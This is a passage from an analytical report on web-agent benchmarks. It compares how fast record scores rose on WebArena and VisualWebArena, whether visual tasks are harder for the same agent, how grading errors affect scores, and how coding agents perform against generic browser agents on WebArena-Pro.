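In the PANDO paper's own run, self-grounded verification matched its published 54.0%, 4.3 points below PANDO. That gap is larger than the basic margin of error, but the two agents used different base models. On the first 100 tasks, self-grounded verification with Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and PANDO scored 50.5%. This result leaves open whether storing skills works better than checking the answer, although 100 tasks are too few to settle the question and PANDO's skill library was still small at that stage.

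PANDO's 58.3% is also less precise than the paper's 95% interval of 56.7% to 59.9% suggests. The standard formula for 910 tasks gives about 55% to 61.5%, before allowing for tasks that share templates. Some of the paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The per-site scores average 57.9%, and a success rate of 50.5% on 100 tasks would mean 50.5 successes.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published VisualWebArena score above 58.3%, and none for the strongest models of late 2026. The newest base models in these results date from early 2026, so 58.3% is a poor guide to what the best current models could do.

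## How fast scores rose compared with WebArena

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released WebArena, VisualWebArena's mostly text-based predecessor, in July 2023. Its 812 tasks use the same shop and forum as VisualWebArena, plus a site for managing an online store, a copy of the code-hosting service GitLab, a map and a copy of Wikipedia. In one task, the agent must find the three best-selling products of January 2023. It opens the store's sales reports, enters the dates and reads three names from a table, without needing to look at any photos.

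By May 2026 the record score was 73.2% on WebArena and 58.3% on VisualWebArena. Scores rose faster on WebArena by all three measures below. But most of the gap between the records opened in 2024, and agents tested on both benchmarks usually score only a few points lower on VisualWebArena.

### The two series of records

WebArena's first GPT-4 agent scored 14.4%, according to Steel.dev's public ranking of agents, *Web navigation benchmark*. SteP, an agent that follows high-level plans written by people, raised the record to 33.5% in April 2024. Four months later, the company Jace AI reported 57.1% for a closed system. OpenAI's computer-using agent, which combined GPT-4o's vision with further training by trial and error, scored slightly higher in January 2025. IBM's CUGA, *Surfer 2* (2025) and ColorBrowserAgent, which uses GPT-5, then raised the record above 70%.

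Two more systems followed in early 2026. *OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which plans and checks the work, with a smaller vision model that finds where to click. *WebTactix*, from an anonymous team, opens several possible next pages in parallel tabs, summarizes each one and continues from the most promising. Its reported score of 74.3% leaves out 13 tasks that produced no valid result. Counting those as failures gives 594 of 812 tasks, or 73.2%.

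| Date | WebArena record | VisualWebArena record |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 14.4%, GPT-4 | |
| January 2024 | | 16.4%, GPT-4V |
| April 2024 | 33.5%, SteP | |
| June 2024 | | 23.4%, ICAL |
| July 2024 | | 26.4%, best-first search |
| August 2024 | 57.1%, Jace AI | |
| October 2024 | | 33.7%, ExACT |
| January 2025 | 58.1%, OpenAI | |
| February 2025 | 61.7%, CUGA | |
| July 2025 | | 50.2%, self-grounded verification |
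| October 2025 | 69.6%, Surfer 2 | 52.9%, WALT |
| December 2025 | 71.2%, ColorBrowserAgent | |
| February 2026 | 71.6%, OpAgent; 73.2%, WebTactix | |
| May 2026 | | 58.3%, PANDO |

Two later WebArena scores are slightly higher, but they come from altered versions of the test. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports 73.6% for a model with 27 billion parameters, after its developers corrected reference answers and grading scripts. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) reports 73.9% on WebArena Verified, the audited version of the benchmark. Both are within a point of WebTactix's score, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so leaving them out of the series makes little difference.

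### Three measures of pace

The simplest measure is percentage points per month. VisualWebArena's record rose over 28 months and WebArena's over 31:

VisualWebArena: (58.3 − 16.4) / 28 = 1.5 points per month

WebArena: (73.2 − 14.4) / 31 = 1.9 points per month

This measure ignores how much room was left. People score 88.7% on VisualWebArena and 78.2% on WebArena, so a second measure is the share of the initial gap to people that agents have closed:

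VisualWebArena: (58.3 − 16.4) / (88.7 − 16.4) = 58%

WebArena: (73.2 − 14.4) / (78.2 − 14.4) = 92%

WebArena's lower human baseline explains part of the difference. If people had scored 88.7% there too, agents would have closed 79% of the gap, still well above the 58% on VisualWebArena.

The third measure is the change in log-odds, where the odds are the number of successes per failure:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

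The record on VisualWebArena rose from 0.2 successes per failure to 1.4, and the record on WebArena rose from 0.17 to 2.7. The log-odds increased by 0.07 a month on VisualWebArena and 0.09 on WebArena, so the odds of success grew by about 7% and 9% a month. Log-odds give more weight to gains near the top of the scale, where each extra percentage point is usually harder to achieve. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while a rise from 85% to 95% adds 1.21 because it cuts failures to a third.

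All three averages depend on the dates chosen. WebArena's record was about 15% in January 2024, when VisualWebArena came out. Measuring both benchmarks from then to May 2026 raises WebArena's average gain to 2.1 percentage points, or 0.10 log-odds, per month.

VisualWebArena's record reached about 34% six months after WebArena's did, passed 50% eleven months after, and reached 58% sixteen months after. Although this lag grew, the gap in points has shrunk since early 2025. In January 2025 the records were 58.1% on WebArena and 33.7% on VisualWebArena, a gap of 24 points. By May 2026 the gap was 15 points, because VisualWebArena's record had risen by 24.6 points and WebArena's by 15.1. VisualWebArena's record also rose faster in log-odds over those 16 months. Its slower overall pace comes from 2024, when WebArena's record roughly quadrupled and VisualWebArena's doubled.

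WebArena scores may also have little room left to rise. On WebArena Verified, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 67.9%, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 70.3% and 71.6%. The best NorthCUA model solved 76% of the tasks that use one site but only 17 of the 48 that use several. The strongest models' scores are now too close together for WebArena to separate them well, so the lack of a new record since February 2026 is weak evidence that web agents have stopped improving.

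### Are visual tasks harder for the same agent?

The record scores on the two benchmarks come from different agents, so the 15-point gap between them doesn't measure how much harder the visual tasks are. Comparing the scores of agents that have run both benchmarks is a better test.

Two of these pairs come from Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2025), who ran several models in BrowserGym, a shared harness for testing web agents. GUI-Owl-1.5, from the Mobile-Agent-v3.5 paper, is a model trained to operate phones, computers and browsers. Agent-as-Annotators is a small model trained on examples that Gemini helped to produce. The other pairs are for systems from earlier sections.

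| Agent | VisualWebArena | WebArena | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first search, GPT-4o | 26.4% | 19.2% | −7.2 |
| BrowserGym, GPT-4o | 26.7% | 31.4% | +4.7 |
| BrowserGym, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 36.2% | +15.2 |
| WALT | 52.9% | 50.1% | −2.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 46.6% | 48.4% | +1.8 |
| WebChallenger | 48.7% | 56.3% | +7.6 |
| Agent-as-Annotators | 33.9% | 41.5% | +7.6 |

Five of the seven agents scored higher on WebArena than on VisualWebArena, but the median difference is only 4.7 points. WALT's and GUI-Owl's differences are within the margin of error. Some agents' setups also differed between the two benchmarks. For example, the best-first search agent received screenshots on VisualWebArena but only text on WebArena, and WebChallenger used a different small vision model on each.

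There is some evidence that agents have trouble with the visual content itself. In the same BrowserGym harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by about 5 points on WebArena, where the tasks are mostly text-based, but lost to it by about 6 on VisualWebArena, so general ability at using websites can't fully explain the scores.

Both benchmarks include a forum that runs on the same software. WebTactix solved 84% of WebArena's forum tasks, its best result on any site, and NorthCUA also had its best result there. On VisualWebArena, the forum was the weakest site for WALT, PANDO and the agent with self-grounded verification. This may be because VisualWebArena's tasks often require the agent to find a particular picture among many posts. But the tasks may also differ in other ways, such as length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vision.

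The other explanation for the gap between the records is that none of the WebArena record holders from 2025 and 2026 appears to have a published VisualWebArena score. WebTactix would need changes to run on VisualWebArena, because it reads pages as text and its base model, DeepSeek-V3.2, doesn't process images. WebArena has also attracted more attempts, which tends to raise the record. Steel.dev ranks 52 systems on it.

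When WALT set the VisualWebArena record in October 2025, its WebArena score was almost 20 points below the WebArena record. An agent as strong as Surfer 2 might well have beaten WALT on VisualWebArena if it had been adapted to visual tasks.

Developers have also raised WebArena scores by training models specifically to operate interfaces, which VisualWebArena's record holders have not done. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* lists 73.6% for the trained agent and 41.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, the general model it was built from. The 41.5% may come from a different set-up, so the 32-point difference isn't a reliable measure of the training's effect. The comparison for NorthCUA is more careful because tasks, tools and step limits were held fixed. A final round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures, raised the largest NorthCUA model's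 score from 69.6% to 73.9%.

Both explanations probably contribute, but the second seems to matter more. If the median difference of 4.7 points held for the best agents, harder tasks would account for about a third of the 15-point gap between the records. OpAgent, which can use screenshots, might then score in the mid-60s on VisualWebArena. This is a rough guess, since the seven differences range from −7 to +15 and none of these agents scores as high as the best on WebArena.

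### Grading errors on both benchmarks

Grading errors could distort the comparison if they were much more common on one benchmark than on the other. Audits of WebArena found that its original grader often rejects successful attempts. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) compared automatic grading of web agents with human judgments and found the same weakness in rule-based graders more generally.

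*WebArena Verified* replaced much of WebArena's grading. The agent now returns its answer in a fixed format, and the grader compares it with the reference according to its type, so a number or date doesn't have to match character for character. For tasks that change something, the grader checks the site's stored data. It no longer uses a language model as a judge or accepts an answer just because it contains the right words. By contrast, Surfer 2's developers used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges for open-ended answers.

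Stricter checks may also lower scores by removing undeserved successes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.9% on the Qwen team's corrected WebArena and 67.9% on WebArena Verified, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.3% and 64.3%. Different harnesses could also explain these drops. Scores on WebArena Verified may not all cover the same tasks. *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of the 812 because its team couldn't download the Wikipedia data.

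In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (October 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on a 165-task selection from WebArena in four set-ups. Human reviewers then checked every attempt the grader had failed against screenshots, action records and the state of the site. In each set-up, the grader had marked 9 to 14 successes as failures, which lowered the score by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Correcting these errors raised the best set-up's score from 30.9% to 38.2%. The errors typically involved right answers in the wrong format or completed changes that the final check overlooked. The reviewers didn't recheck attempts that the grader had passed, so the net error could be smaller.

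GPT-5.5 scored 69.5% on WebArena in the Qwen team's test, about 31 points above its best corrected score from Gan and colleagues. They gave the agent a simplified text version of each page and at most 25 actions, which probably explains much more of the difference than grading does.

Grading errors on VisualWebArena are probably no larger than on WebArena, since all of Andrade and colleagues' repairs together added about 6 points. Successes wrongly graded as failures therefore probably explain little of the gap between the record scores on the two benchmarks. They matter more when comparing agents with people on WebArena, where the best agents are only 5 points behind. If grading errors lowered the agents' scores by a few points, agents may already have caught up, unless the same errors also lowered the human score.

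### WebArena-Pro and current agents

WebArena-Pro (Kerboua and colleagues, November 2026) tests newer models on 300 tasks across 20 new self-hosted sites, modelled on services such as Slack, Figma and Airbnb. Each task has its own template, and the harness resets the sites before every task. Seventy-nine tasks involve audio or video. In one, the agent must check whether an electronics video shows any soldering.

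Kerboua and colleagues compared a generic browser agent with coding agents. The browser agent chooses one action at a time, using a description of the page and a marked screenshot. The coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are built for writing software, and the researchers gave them browser controls.

| Agent | Base model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.3% |
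| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% |
| OpenCode | Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% |
| OpenCode | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% |
| Generic agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% |
| Generic agent | Gemma 4 31B | 30.3% |
| Generic agent | Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3% |

The top coding agents use newer models, so their 32-point lead over the best generic agents isn't all due to the harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro allows a closer comparison because it ran in both a generic browser harness and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. It scored 18 points higher in OpenCode. The two versions had different tools for audio and video, but the gap was even larger on the 221 tasks that need neither, with 47.5% in OpenCode and 26.2% in the generic harness. A low score in a generic harness can therefore greatly understate what a model can do on websites. Kerboua and colleagues caution that the shared limit of 50 steps doesn't give every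 agent the same amount of computation.

The coding agents weren't necessarily more expensive. Running all 300 tasks cost $166 with GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex and $386 with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, compared with about $800 for the generic agent with Opus 4.7.

Images no longer seem to be the main obstacle for the strongest models. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 solved 78% of the 23 tasks that require watching a video, using still frames and transcripts. It solved only 15% of the 20 tasks that require listening, where it had to rely on transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which processed the audio directly, solved 10% of those. Tasks that span several sites were also difficult, and Codex solved 52% of them, compared with 67% of single-site tasks.

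These scores can't be added to the WebArena or VisualWebArena series because the sites and tasks are new, and a task counts as solved only if the agent meets every item on a list of criteria, some of which a language model judges. To make the benchmark harder, Kerboua and colleagues also discarded candidate tasks that a test agent solved on its first attempt. A score of 62.3% on the remaining tasks could reflect more skill than 73% on WebArena.

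WebArena-Pro's scores may not be consistent over time yet either. Kerboua and colleagues reported 37.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, then the best result, in an earlier version of the paper. The November version reports 30.3% for the same model as a generic agent.
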